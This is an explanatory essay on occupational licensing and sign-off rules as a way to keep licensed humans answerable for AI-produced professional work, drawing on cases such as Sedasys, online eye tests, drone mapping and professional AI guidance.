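# Can occupational licensing keep humans accountable when AI does professional work?

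## What an occupational licence does and how it makes people answerable

An occupational licence is government permission that a person must have to lawfully do a particular kind of work for pay. Doctors, lawyers, pharmacists and electricians commonly need one, and in many places hairdressers do too. Applicants usually have to complete training and pass an examination, and a public authority can take the licence away from a holder who does bad work or breaks the rules. Legislators wrote most licensing laws assuming that the licence holder would do the work. AI systems can now do a good part of that work, and the same laws are now also used as a way to keep a competent person in charge of what a machine produces and answerable for it. It is not yet clear how well they do this, and most of the evidence is American.

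Renewing a prescription is a small example of licensed work. When a patient's prescription for daily blood pressure tablets runs out, his doctor looks at recent readings and blood tests, checks that nothing else he takes will interact badly with the drug, and usually renews it. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that state and federal laws in the United States limit prescribing to licensed medical professionals. Neither a well-read friend nor a computer program may therefore renew the prescription. Utah set this rule aside for one AI service in January 2026. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it was the first state to let a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor.

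### Licences, certificates, registers and titles

The economist Milton Friedman, in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), distinguished three levels of control. Under registration, anyone may do the work after putting their name on an official list. Under certification, the state vouches for people who have shown some skill, but others may still do the same work without a certificate. Under licensing, anyone who practises without permission risks a fine or a jail sentence. Certification often works through a protected title. In some American states of Friedman's day, only people who had passed an examination could call themselves architects, but anyone could charge for advice on building a house.

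American labour statisticians use "certification" for credentials that private bodies issue, while Friedman used it for those that the government issues. Either kind is optional, so if medicine had only certification, any person or program could renew the patient's prescription, provided that nobody passed them off as a certified doctor. Of these forms of control, only a licence can require a human to take part in the transaction.

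An occupational licence works through reserved tasks, such as prescribing, which the law allows only licence holders to perform. The OECD's *Competition and Regulation in the Professions and Occupations* (2024) also describes a looser kind of reservation, in which the statute leaves a task open to anyone but insurers pay only if a licensed specialist carries it out. If a legislature opened a task to AI, that alone would not change what insurers reimburse.

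Scope of practice is the set of tasks that holders of a particular licence may perform, and its boundaries can be very fine. The labour economist Morris Kleiner told the US Senate, for example, that a licensed practical nurse in a hospital may not do a task that legislators or a licensing board have assigned to respiratory therapists. The law can also let one person do the work and require another to approve it. According to *The Influence of Occupational Licensing and Regulation* (2017), an unlicensed electrician can carry out many installations, but a licensed one must inspect them and certify that they are safe. An approval by which a licensed person takes responsibility for a piece of work is called a sign-off, and the person who gives it is the signer. AI can readily take the unlicensed worker's place in this arrangement.

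In the United States, a public state licensing board usually enforces the rules and grants, suspends and revokes licences. In some other countries, a professional association regulates its own members. American boards have long drawn their members from the trade itself, which is compared in a joke repeated in an OECD paper to rabbits guarding the lettuce. Friedman quoted the legal scholar Walter Gellhorn, who found in the 1950s that 75% of boards consisted entirely of licensed practitioners of the occupation.

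Still, the board makes a doctor answerable in a way that an ordinary employee is not. Her name is on the prescription, and if she ignored a blood test and the drug harmed the patient, he can sue her for malpractice, which means harm caused by work that falls below the skill and caution the law expects of a reasonable doctor. He can also complain to the board. If her employer dismisses her, she can practise somewhere else, but if the board revokes her licence, she can no longer use a decade of training. There is no comparable threat to a program. How much the threat matters to the doctor depends on how ready the board is to carry it out.

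### How many workers need one

About 35 million employed Americans, or 21.6%, held a licence in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. The share was 71.3% among healthcare practitioners and technicians and 59.8% in legal occupations, but 19.1% in architecture and engineering and 6.4% in computing and mathematics. Licensing therefore covers most people who might use an AI system to treat a patient but very few who might build one.

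Other countries license a similar share of their workers. The OECD paper puts it at about 22% in the European Union and 18% in Australia. *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (Hartley and Kleiner, 2026) compared surveys from 44 countries and found that the typical country licenses roughly a quarter of its workers, with Denmark lowest at 14% and India highest at 42.5%. The surveys concentrate on formal employment, so the figures may be less reliable for countries with large informal sectors.

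Licensing requirements are also rarely repealed. By one estimate, only about 5% of American workers had a licence in the 1950s, and the share has grown since. Cramer and Nunn (2025), in *What new data tell us about the growth of occupational licensure*, calculated that an occupation licensed in a given state in any year between 1950 and 2020 was still licensed there a year later 99.9% of the time. If the requirement for a human professional in medicine or law weakens, this is more likely to happen through exceptions, waivers or a narrower view of what the licence holder must personally do than through outright repeal.

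### The argument over licensing

The economic case for licensing starts from the fact that clients cannot see the quality of what they are buying. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) used second-hand cars to explain how a market can decay when only sellers know that quality. Buyers offer the price of an average car, so owners of good cars decline to sell, the average quality drops, and the price falls again. In 1979 Hayne Leland showed that such markets generally decay in this way, and that a minimum quality standard, which licensing is one way to set, leaves people better off in some of them.

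Professional services are an acute case because the buyer often cannot judge the quality even afterwards. A patient who feels well six months after his renewal does not know whether his doctor read the blood tests or skipped them and was lucky. Poor work can also harm other people. In an example from the OECD paper, a poor audit may suit the company that pays for it but mislead the investors and creditors who rely on it. Even Friedman, who rejected the idea that the state should protect people from their own ignorance, accepted that an incompetent physician might cause an epidemic.

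Leland warned that a profession that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high. In a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer agency, Michael Metzger agreed that the lemons problem is general but found that a minimum standard may or may not be socially desirable. Buyers' ignorance therefore does not settle whether a given licence is worth having.

Friedman went much further, arguing that licensing almost inevitably becomes a tool with which producers obtain a monopoly. Barbers, for example, care far more about barbering law than their customers, who hardly think about it. In medicine, he traced the profession's control to the schools. Almost every state licensed only graduates of approved medical schools, and the states generally used the list drawn up by the American Medical Association, the doctors' own organisation. Where clients lack information,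 he thought certification would provide it and leave them free to choose.

Kleiner (2000), in *Occupational Licensing*, weighed the claimed gain in quality against restricted supply and higher prices, and in his Senate testimony he too favoured certification. Licensing raises the price of licensed services by 3 to 13%, according to Edward Timmons in an encyclopedia entry excerpted in Econlib's *Timmons on Occupational Licensing*. Hartley and Kleiner found wages 6 to 19% higher for licensed workers than for comparable unlicensed ones. The evidence that clients get better work is weak. The Conversable Economist's *Occupational Licensing US and International* (2026) reports, using figures from Joshua Gottlieb and Sean Nicholson, that the US population grew by 50% between 1980 and 2025 while first-year places in traditional medical schools grew by 34%, though there were 2.3 applicants for every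 place in 2025. The country has 2.7 practising physicians per 1,000 people, against an OECD average of 3.8. These figures are consistent with Friedman's account but don't prove it. The low number of doctors does explain why there is ready demand for a machine that can renew prescriptions.

Both the risk of harm to consumers and organising by practitioners help explain where licences come from. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) traces the history of licensing laws for more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020. States were more likely to license an occupation, and did so earlier, if mistakes could seriously harm consumers. The probability of regulation also rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years of the founding of a state professional association.

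AI affects both sides of this argument. An examination that a doctor passed years ago is poor evidence about the software she now uses. Friedman's remedy also looks stronger for a program than for a person, since a tester can run the program on thousands of cases and publish its error rate. But a published error rate doesn't make anyone answerable for harm to a particular patient, and a licence can still help with that. However, a board will insist on a human signature whether it wants to protect patients or its members' incomes. *Regulation and Oversight Matter*, from the National Association of State Boards of Accountancy, publicised a survey in which 69% of 1,200 US voters agreed that AI could increase public safety risks without rigorous licensing and expert human oversight. An alliance that campaigns for professional licensing commissioned the survey. The voters may well be right, but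 whether requiring a signature is justified depends on what the signer does.

### Five ways the law can require a person

Licences are one of several legal devices that keep a human in the process. *Human-by-Law* (Will Rinehart, 2026) sorts these requirements into five types. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has imagined everyone having a superintelligent lawyer, and Rinehart asks what good that would be when a human lawyer still has to file the motion.

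The law may reserve an act, such as prescribing, for licence holders. Rinehart regards this as the strongest exclusion, because a machine cannot qualify for the licence on its own. A federal court in North Carolina, for example, upheld a restriction under which drone operators who sold maps and models were practising surveying without a licence. The law may instead require only that people be present. American freight trains must carry two crew members, whereas European countries have gone down to one. It may reserve the decision, so that software can assemble all the evidence but a doctor must make the final diagnosis. It may require someone to control the machine, as with airline pilots, who may do very little for most of a flight. It may also just require a person to bear responsibility, as when a corporate officer certifies a regulatory filing that other people prepared.

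Rules about who performs a task, who decides and who takes the blame differ greatly in how much human judgement they secure, and one can become another without any change in the statute. Suppose software reads a patient's record and drafts a prescription renewal, and the doctor clicks to approve it. She has still formally prescribed, but in practice a rule about who performs the task has become a rule about who decides. If she approves drafts in batches, it has become a rule about who takes the blame.

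### Four tests of a sign-off

A sign-off keeps a competent and answerable person in charge only if the signer has the competence and information to judge the work, the time to do so, the power to refuse to sign, and something to lose if the work is bad.

The doctor with the blood-pressure patient can satisfy the law and still fail any of these tests. She may see the software's recommendation without the blood test behind it. She may have eight seconds for each renewal. Her employer may count every refusal against her, or her contract may shift all the liability to the company, so that a careless approval has no consequences for her. If the signer can't catch errors because she has too little time, information or freedom to refuse, the review is nominal, but from outside it looks like a real one because it carries the same signature. Of Rinehart's five types of rule, one that merely assigns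 responsibility secures only the last test, and one that requires a person to be present secures none.

### What AI can do in licensed work

On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published results for MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors, one of whom challenges the others' reasoning. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), it was right on about 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against about 36% for doctors who were free to look things up. In one example, a patient had repeated falls, weak legs, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 working alone investigated nerve disease. MAI-DxO connected the gum problems with an earlier stomach bypass and a diet almost without fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and found scurvy.

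The doctors in that comparison were general physicians (Revell, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, 2026), and the cases were simulations built from old records. Emergency medicine is closer to ordinary practice. In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, researchers from Harvard Medical School and a Boston hospital gave emergency cases to a preview version of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. At the first assessment, when little is known about the patient, the model gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50% for two senior physicians, according to Reason's *AI is already beating human doctors in medical tests* (2026).

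Results like these make the test of competence harder to meet, though less than the percentages suggest. A doctor who would never have thought of scurvy can still read a vitamin C result, and checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Where no comparable lab test exists, she has to weigh her judgement against that of a system that is right more often than she is, and it is hard to say when she should overrule it. With the blood-pressure renewal, she knows exactly what to look for, but she may not have time to look if software sends her several hundred renewals a day.

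## How licensing laws have blocked, shaped or let through earlier technology

Machines could do part of a professional's work long before language models, and licensing affected those earlier machines in very different ways. Professions tended to resist machines that would replace their members and to buy machines that made their members faster. They had much less say over work that the law did not reserve for them or that customers could do themselves. People can also easily blame a profession for a failure that had other causes, as with the sedation machine Sedasys.

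### The sedation machine

Propofol is a sedative that takes effect and wears off quickly, which suits short procedures such as colonoscopies. Its American label restricts it to people trained in general anaesthesia. According to *Developments in procedural sedation for adults*, the share of outpatient colonoscopies in the United States involving anaesthesia services rose from 16.7% in 2006 to 58.1% in 2015, at considerable expense and with little effect on the quality of the procedures.

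Johnson & Johnson designed Sedasys so that other doctors and nurses could give the drug to healthy adults. Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) put the cost of sedation at $150 to $200 per procedure with the machine, compared with $2,000 without it. Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System* (2013) estimated that 15 million Americans were candidates for the procedures.

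The machine needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration, whose *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013) explains how it worked. A pump delivered the first dose over three minutes while sensors monitored the patient's oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. The machine also checked the patient's responsiveness by prompting him to squeeze a handheld switch. If his oxygen began to fall, it paused the drug and resumed at a lower rate. If he stopped breathing, it cut off the drug until a clinician restarted it.

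The American Society of Anesthesiologists opposed Sedasys, Johnson & Johnson's computer-assisted sedation system. Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* lists the society's objections, including a lack of safety data and the machine's inability to prevent or manage a loss of consciousness. An outside advisory panel recommended approval in May 2009, but the FDA refused it the following year, as AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System* reports. Europe and Canada approved the machine in May 2010. The FDA approved it in May 2013, on condition that an anaesthesia professional be on site whenever anyone used it.

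The anaesthesiologists had money at stake, but evidence also supported the condition. In the main trial, colonoscopy patients on Sedasys had fewer and milder drops in oxygen than patients on the usual sedatives, and they recovered faster. However, the machine sedated people too deeply more often, and someone has to be able to rescue a patient when that happens. The FDA also set out how the company could get the condition lifted. One study was to follow 866 patients, and the condition would stay if staff had a single confirmed failure to respond to an alarm. Another was to follow 7,430 patients, and the condition would stay if an anaesthesia professional had to perform two rescues. Licensing statutes seldom include a test for when they should be removed, and states hardly ever repeal them.

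The company launched Sedasys in October 2014 and withdrew it in March 2016. Only a handful of facilities had used it, according to Gapinski's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*. Engadget attributed the slow uptake partly to the anaesthesiologists' campaign. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study* also cites that opposition, along with limits in the design, and concludes that most hospitals had nothing to gain financially.

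Other accounts put more weight on the machine's limitations. Mahmoud and Mason (2018), in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, point out that Sedasys could lower the dose by itself but not raise it, that its dosing schedule was too slow for clinics with fast turnover, and that it was approved only for moderate sedation. Both are anaesthesiologists, so they are not neutral either. Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara (2014), in *SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation*, had warned before the launch that these procedures often require deep sedation and that the machine might increase costs. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* records a May 2015 recall, in the most serious class, after the wrong disinfectants degraded the control unit's plastic. Johnson & Johnson was also cutting about 3,000 jobs in its medical device business at the time.

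The rule that hurt Sedasys most came from the device regulator; no licensing board banned the machine. The rule required clinics to keep an anaesthetist on site, although the machine was supposed to make one unnecessary. This must have reduced the saving, especially for small clinics with no anaesthetist of their own. But the machine was also too slow and sedated too lightly, so it would probably have sold badly anyway, and nobody has separated the effect of the rule from the effect of these flaws.

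### Online eye tests

Online eye tests are a clearer case, because the same product was on sale in most states but not in South Carolina. Opternative, a Chicago company later renamed Visibly, let people test their eyesight at home by standing ten feet from a computer screen and answering questions by voice or phone. Users had to be between 18 and 55 and to have had a lens prescription before. The test was free. For $35, the company sent the results to an eye doctor licensed in the user's state, who decided whether to write and sign a prescription.

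In 2016 South Carolina barred eye doctors from prescribing glasses or contact lenses solely on the basis of an online vision test. A doctor may still use the test alongside an examination in person, but then the patient has to make the trip the test was meant to avoid. The state Supreme Court recounts the law's history in *Opternative, Inc. v. South Carolina Board of Medical Examiners* (FindLaw). The state's optometrists lobbied for the law. The governor vetoed it because she believed it would stifle competition for the benefit of a single industry, and legislators overrode her by 98 votes to 1 in one chamber and 39 to 3 in the other. Local eye doctors stopped accepting the test, and Opternative, the company that offered it, left the state.

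It sued that October and lost in January 2026. The court applied a standard that requires a challenger to disprove every conceivable justification for a law, which very few can do. Two eye specialists had testified that an in-person examination can reveal glaucoma, cataracts and diabetes, and that a badly fitting contact lens can scar the eye before the patient notices anything. The court acknowledged that parts of their testimony supported the opposite conclusion, but held that legislators could reasonably have relied on the rest. The judgment cites no patient harmed by the online test.

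The court had a good point about the doctor's limited information. In most telemedicine the doctor looks at a photograph or video of the patient, but a doctor who receives only answers to an eye chart never sees the eye. She can confirm that the lens strength is right but has no chance of noticing a disease. Legislators could have addressed this by requiring a recent examination or an image of the eye, but they took the decision away from the doctor instead.

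Eye specialists disagreed about the danger. Holdman (2026), in *SC Supreme Court upholds ban of online eye exams*, reports that the test was in use in 35 states and that South Carolina's ophthalmologists, who are medical doctors, did not share the optometrists' concern. One of them, Kurt Heitman, said that young, healthy people with glasses don't need an office visit every year. The company's lawyers argued that optometrists make money by selling glasses to patients who come in. The chairman of the optometrists' association dismissed this as what such companies always say in court. In *How South Carolina's eye care laws are blocking telemedicine innovation* (KevinMD, 2024), the same lawyers describe an association slide showing the company's name crossed out in red. Whatever the optometrists' motives were, the test disappeared from South Carolina because of the law, not because of poor sales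 or a federal safety regulator.

### Maps and the surveyor's licence

A licensing board can also stop a new product without any new law by deciding that it falls within a task already reserved for license holders. The North Carolina drone case began this way, when the state's surveying board told the operator, Michael Jones, to stop offering aerial maps. He argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers making and selling maps. Fortune (2024) reported that a federal appeals court rejected this argument in May 2024. According to CLEAR's *North Carolina case on drone mapping license*, the court held that the law mainly regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally.

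Vizaline, a company in Mississippi, fared better. It used a program to draw the property boundaries described in deeds on satellite photographs, and sold the results to community banks. The Land Title Association of Mississippi's *Licensing and the First Amendment* explains that the banks wanted to avoid paying for a full survey of cheap properties that served as collateral. Vizaline didn't present its maps as a substitute for a survey, but the state board still sued to close the business and take its profits.

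Vizaline then brought its own suit, which a trial court dismissed, ruling that surveyor licensing raised no free speech issue. A different federal appeals court reversed that decision in 2020 (Justia, *Vizaline, LLC v. Tracy*, 2020). It held that the company could challenge the licensing requirement on free speech grounds, but did not rule the requirement unconstitutional. The board settled that December. According to a statement by the Institute for Justice (2020), the law firm that represented Vizaline, the board agreed that drawing lines on satellite photographs from public data is not surveying.

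The two rulings therefore do not directly conflict. One court upheld a surveying restriction, while the other allowed a challenge to proceed, and that case then ended in a settlement. Jones's lawyers still contrasted the Mississippi case with his when they asked the Supreme Court to hear his case in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Guidry, Gedge and Knight, 2024). The Supreme Court declined in April 2026, but a petition for rehearing was pending in June, according to MG+M's *Drones, Maps, and the First Amendment* (2026).

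Rinehart finds that courts are reluctant to let automation bypass licensing laws, but the Mississippi settlement shows that boards sometimes give way. Much of what an AI system produces is information, like a map, so how far licensing laws can restrict it depends heavily on whether courts treat selling that information as speech or as professional conduct. The Supreme Court's refusal leaves that question open.

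### Tools that professions adopted

Professions have rarely fought tools their own members could buy. VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program, appeared in 1979 and automated calculations accountants and their clerks had done by hand. The OECD reports that the United States has 400,000 fewer bookkeepers and accounting clerks than in 1980 but over 600,000 more accountants. Cheaper calculation let accountants offer more sophisticated analysis, and clients bought more of it. The American economy also grew a great deal over those decades, so the spreadsheet can't explain the whole change.

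Licensing did not block the automation of accounting arithmetic because it never covered that work. American law reserves audit opinions for licensed accountants, but anyone may do the arithmetic. Most of those who lost work were unlicensed clerks, while accountants kept the right to sign audit opinions and had more services to sell.

Engineers took up design software in much the same way. The European Commission's *Study on the impact of regulatory environment on digital automation* (2021) asked professionals in 12 countries which activities they had automated. Among engineers and architects, the most common answer was invoicing, followed by creating, planning and designing projects. In interviews, engineers and lawyers saw online providers as complementing their own services, while accountants and architects saw them as direct competitors.

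Professions are more likely to oppose AI products that threaten licence holders, as Sedasys did, than products that threaten only their assistants, as the spreadsheet did. A doctor will see software that drafts prescription renewals for her approval as similar to a spreadsheet, because it saves her time and leaves her in charge. The software will probably meet little resistance, even though it takes over more of her judgement than the spreadsheet took from accountants. A profession that defends its members' position will not necessarily ensure that they review the software's work well.

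### Work that the licence did not reach

Licensing laws barely affected tax software. Most American states let anyone prepare other people's tax returns for pay. Even a strict licence would not have stopped taxpayers from using a program to complete their own returns, since licensing governs work done for others. Software companies could therefore sell directly to the public, and no board could require a professional's signature.

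LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, had a harder time because American states do reserve the practice of law for licensed lawyers. Its software fills in a document from the customer's answers to a questionnaire, and state bars have disputed whether this amounts to practising law without a licence. Choosing a clause from the client's answers falls somewhere between selling a book of blank forms, which isn't legal advice, and the work of a lawyer who picks the right clause for a client, which clearly is. LegalZoom still grew into a national business. According to the OECD paper, tools of this kind produce customised documents for businesses at a fraction of the cost of hiring a lawyer, and firms outside the profession can now compete with lawyers for customers.

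Professional rules may even restrict licence holders in ways that don't apply to outsiders. The European researchers interviewed a company that resolves court disputes online with predictive AI and charges only clients who win. Some EU countries prohibit lawyers from charging this way.

This route gives customers cheaper help, but it removes the licensed person who would be accountable for mistakes. If a tax program misses a source of income, the authorities will pursue the taxpayer, and there is no preparer who could lose a licence. That may be acceptable for a simple tax return, but it is harder to accept for a will, because the mistake will be discovered only after the customer has died.

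### What European professionals reported

The European Commission's study is the broadest attempt to measure how much licensing slows technology in general, which individual cases can't show. It surveyed architects, engineers, lawyers and accountants in August and September 2020 and received 8,157 usable responses. Of those who answered, 71% were self-employed and 84% had at least begun to automate.

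The study covered much more than AI. Its questionnaire, *EU Survey on digital automation in professional services*, defined digital automation as adopting digital technologies to make business processes more effective and efficient. Respondents most often automated invoicing and payments. The researchers combined each respondent's automated activities, technologies and spending on information technology into an index, and larger firms scored higher on it.

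The table shows each profession's average score and how many of the 12 countries reserve tasks for it. The last column lists the rules associated with a lower chance of having started to automate.

| Profession | Automation index | Countries with reserved tasks | Rules linked to not starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants | 2.36 | 7 | Qualification requirements |
| Lawyers | 2.11 | 12 | Reserved tasks |
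| Engineers | 2.10 | 8 | None clearly |
| Architects | 2.04 | 10 | Several, including compulsory insurance, fee rules and compulsory membership of a professional body |

Accountants have the fewest tasks reserved for them by law and automate the most, as a critic of licensing would expect. But lawyers, the most strictly regulated of the four professions, automate as much as engineers and slightly more than architects. Four averages are too few to support a conclusion either way.

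Regulatory constraints ranked fifth of the eight obstacles to automation that respondents rated, scoring 3.30 out of 5. Cost (3.64), a shortage of skills (3.51), cumbersome public administration (3.38) and features of the service that prevent it from going digital (3.36) scored higher. Limits of the technological infrastructure (3.06), the reliability of new technology (2.95) and a lack of commitment from staff or managers (2.95) scored lower. The questionnaire gave data protection as its example of a regulatory constraint, so the 3.30 is not a score for licensing.

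The statistical analysis used an index of perceived regulation, which combined respondents' ratings of how far each of a list of professional rules might be an obstacle to automation. Professionals who perceived more obstacles were significantly less likely to have started automating. High costs and a lack of skills were also associated with not starting, while larger firms and those with fast internet were more likely to have started. The results were not statistically significant for some individual professions.

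In a second model, which covered how much people had automated once they had started, the relationship reversed. Those who had automated more perceived more regulation. The researchers suggest that heavy users are more aware of the rules because they have run into them. This is plausible, but it weakens the first result. If experience shapes how people rate the rules, someone who never wanted to automate may also blame regulation for a decision he made for other reasons.

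A further problem with the finding for lawyers is that the study compared those who regarded the reservation of legal work as an obstacle with those who did not. All 12 countries reserve legal work, so the study had no lawyers working without a reservation to use as a comparison. A separate analysis of company accounts used an index of the actual rules and found that stricter regulation went with lower productivity and higher mark-ups in all four professions. That is relevant to the general case against licensing, but the analysis did not measure automation.

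The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe (CCBE), which represents the bars of 45 countries, criticized the study later in 2021. CCBE (2021) pointed out that only 9 Spanish and 12 French lawyers had answered, compared with 535 Italians. It also objected that the study called its discovery of "no win, no fee" services significant based on a single interview. The study suggests that insurance premiums and membership dues might leave firms less money to invest in technology, but bar dues in Germany are only €300 to €400 a year. The bars also could not see how advertising restrictions, which lawyers in the survey had named as their main regulatory obstacle, would hold back technology in Germany, where lawyers face practically no special restrictions of this kind.

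These are fair criticisms, and the first is serious for any claim about European lawyers as a whole. The CCBE also argued that higher productivity is a poor goal in legal services, because a client needs a lawyer who will listen for as long as it takes. This is less convincing, since many people can't afford a lawyer for even an hour. The CCBE represents the profession whose rules were under scrutiny, and it asked the Commission not to base policy on the study. Yet it agrees with the survey on at least the importance of cost. Its later roadmap on innovation, CCBE (2026), lists resources and costs first among the barriers, followed by technology and resistance to change.

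The study was part of a long effort by the European Commission to get governments to relax professional rules. In 2021 the Commission acknowledged that only a handful of member states had removed disproportionate regulation since its 2017 recommendations, and that some had tightened their rules.

### Causal evidence

There is little causal evidence on whether licensing slows the adoption of AI. A study of people who do the same task under different licensing laws would provide better evidence than a comparison of doctors with programmers, whose work differs in many ways besides licensing.

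In *Does Occupational Licensing Reduce Value Creation on Digital Platforms?*, Blair and Fisher (2023) studied an older technology, a website that matches households with tradespeople. They used more than 20 million searches to measure the acceptance rate, which is how often a customer found at least one worker who could legally do the job and would accept the request. After New Jersey began licensing swimming pool contractors in 2019, its acceptance rate for that work fell by an average of 10.2 percentage points, or 16%, relative to the other states, and the drop lasted for the next two years.

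They also compared neighbouring counties across a state border where only one state licensed a given task. Licensing lowered the acceptance rate by 13.9 percentage points, or 25%. Customers searched no more often on the licensed side, so the whole difference came from a shortage of available workers. Fisher worked for Angi, a home services company with an interest in lighter licensing, but the border comparison is a sound method.

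The website remained legal and in use in every state, but it worked less well where the law allowed fewer people to do the job. AI systems that need a professional's approval are likely to face a similar limit, because the software can produce unlimited drafts while the number of people who may sign them hardly changes. A company then has to turn customers away, pay more for signers, or give each signer more to approve.

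Blair and Fisher also asked 1,200 providers of home services how licensing would affect the acceptance rate, and the providers expected it to rise. People who work under licensing rules can evidently misjudge their effects, which is another reason for caution about the European survey, whose main results depend on professionals' own ratings of the rules.

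## What a signature commits a professional to, and whether it changes conduct

If software writes the drafts and only licence holders may approve them, accountability depends heavily on what the signer must do before signing. American law sets very different requirements for different professions.

| Profession | What the person signs | What the signer must do first |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | A seal on plans | Direct the work from the start |
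| Audit partner | An opinion on a company's accounts | Supervise the team and review its main judgements |
| Lawyer | A court filing | Make a reasonable inquiry into its facts and law |
| Physician | An order, or a co-signature on someone else's note | For an order, decide on the treatment; for a co-signature, anything from attending the visit to reading the note |
| Pharmacist | The release of a filled prescription | Check that it is safe for the patient and correctly filled |

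### The engineer's seal

American engineers may put their seal only on work they were in "responsible charge" of. The model law that state engineering boards draft together defines this as direct control and personal supervision. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) interprets it as involvement from conception to completion. An engineer who only reviews finished drawings, however carefully, doesn't qualify.

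The Alabama Administrative Code requires an engineer who seals plans to have made the technical decisions in them. Georgia lets an engineer seal only plans that she or an employee prepared, and she must have daily contact with any unlicensed person who worked on them. A computer program is not an employee, but Georgia's board could treat it as the engineer's tool, like a calculator, and still count her as having prepared the plans. That is easy to accept when the program calculates the load on a beam she designed, but much harder to accept when it designs the building.

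North Carolina had a similar restriction until 2024, when the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors removed the word "employee" from its rule (*Responsible Charge Rule Amendment Article*, 2024). The board, which also stopped Michael Jones from selling drone maps, applied the new rule to AI in its July 2025 *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*. An engineer who uses AI must keep direct control of the work, oversee all input data, and be able to reproduce the output without AI. She should not use AI for a kind of project in which she isn't already competent. She must also keep records of the inputs, the processing methods and her own validation, which the board can inspect in addition to her seal.

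These terms are demanding, and the one about reproducing the output is hard to interpret. An engineer can calculate by hand whether a beam will hold. If a program compares 50,000 bridge layouts and picks the lightest, she can confirm that the chosen layout is strong enough, but nobody could repeat the search by hand. Read literally, the guidelines forbid the most valuable uses of AI. The board may mean only that she must be able to design such a bridge by ordinary methods, but that ability would not prove that she examined this particular design. The guidelines also expect her to review work in progress, which is hardly possible when a program finishes a design in four minutes.

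### Audit partners and lawyers

An audit partner signs for her team's work, much of which she has not seen herself. She plans and supervises the audit but need not test any invoices. International standards expect her to be involved enough throughout to judge whether the team's important decisions were sound. Her opinion gives reasonable assurance, not a guarantee, that the accounts contain no errors large enough to mislead investors.

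AI fits easily into this arrangement because it can take over a junior auditor's tasks. In 2024 staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States, reported that firms expected supervisors' duties to stay the same when teams used generative AI. Britain's Financial Reporting Council, which published guidance on AI in audits in June 2025, also found that the largest firms were not formally monitoring how their automated tools affected audit quality. A partner knows from experience what juniors tend to get wrong. Unless her firm collects similar information about its software, she will know less about where to look for errors, though she still has the same duty to supervise.

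Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires lawyers to sign the documents they file in American federal civil cases. By filing, a lawyer certifies that she has made an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances" and that, to the best of her knowledge, the legal arguments are at least tenable and the factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will. Until 1983, a lawyer only needed an honest belief that there were good grounds for the filing. Courts now ask whether a reasonable lawyer would have checked more. She may sign a brief that a junior colleague or a chatbot drafted, but she remains responsible for what it says. Courts have sanctioned lawyers who filed citations that AI had invented.

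A separate duty covers supervision. The American Bar Association's (ABA) model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, require lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the people who help them meet professional standards. In 2012 the ABA changed the title of the rule on non-lawyers from "assistants" to "assistance", to make clear that outside services count. Its Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applied these duties to generative AI. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do, but they don't have to become experts in the technology. How much they must verify depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory, and state courts and bar authorities decide what to enforce.

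In one of its examples, a lawyer uses AI to summarise many long contracts. She need not read them all if she has already tested the tool on a smaller set, compared its summaries with the documents and found them accurate. This is far more permissive than North Carolina's rule for engineers, because she vouches for most of the summaries after checking only a sample. Whether that is safe depends on the size of the sample. If the tool gets 1% of summaries wrong, a lawyer who checks 20 of them has about an 82% chance of finding no mistake, and a set of 500 contracts would still contain about five bad summaries. That may be tolerable in a first review of old contracts, but not when one missed clause could cause a merger to fail.

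### Doctors and pharmacists

A doctor's signature on an order records her own decision about treatment, even if a nurse measured the blood pressure and a program suggested the drug. A co-signature goes on a note written by someone else, such as a trainee, and what it commits the doctor to varies by rule.

Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, has one of the stricter rules. It generally pays a teaching doctor for a trainee's visit with a patient only if the teaching doctor was there for the key part. Its manual gives "Agree with above", followed by a signature, as an example of inadequate documentation. For some routine visits, however, the teaching doctor only has to be nearby and may supervise up to four trainees at a time. These rules govern payment rather than licensing, so a doctor who signs without having been there has usually broken a billing rule, whether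 or not her licensing board would object.

In April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the American boards, said that a doctor is responsible for her use of AI and is expected to have a reason for following its recommendation. She therefore has to judge the output, but she doesn't have to control how the software produces it. A doctor who renews blood pressure tablets because the readings are stable and the kidney tests are normal has a reason, even if she doesn't know how the software reached the same conclusion. She would not meet the Federation's expectation if she renewed them only because the software recommended it.

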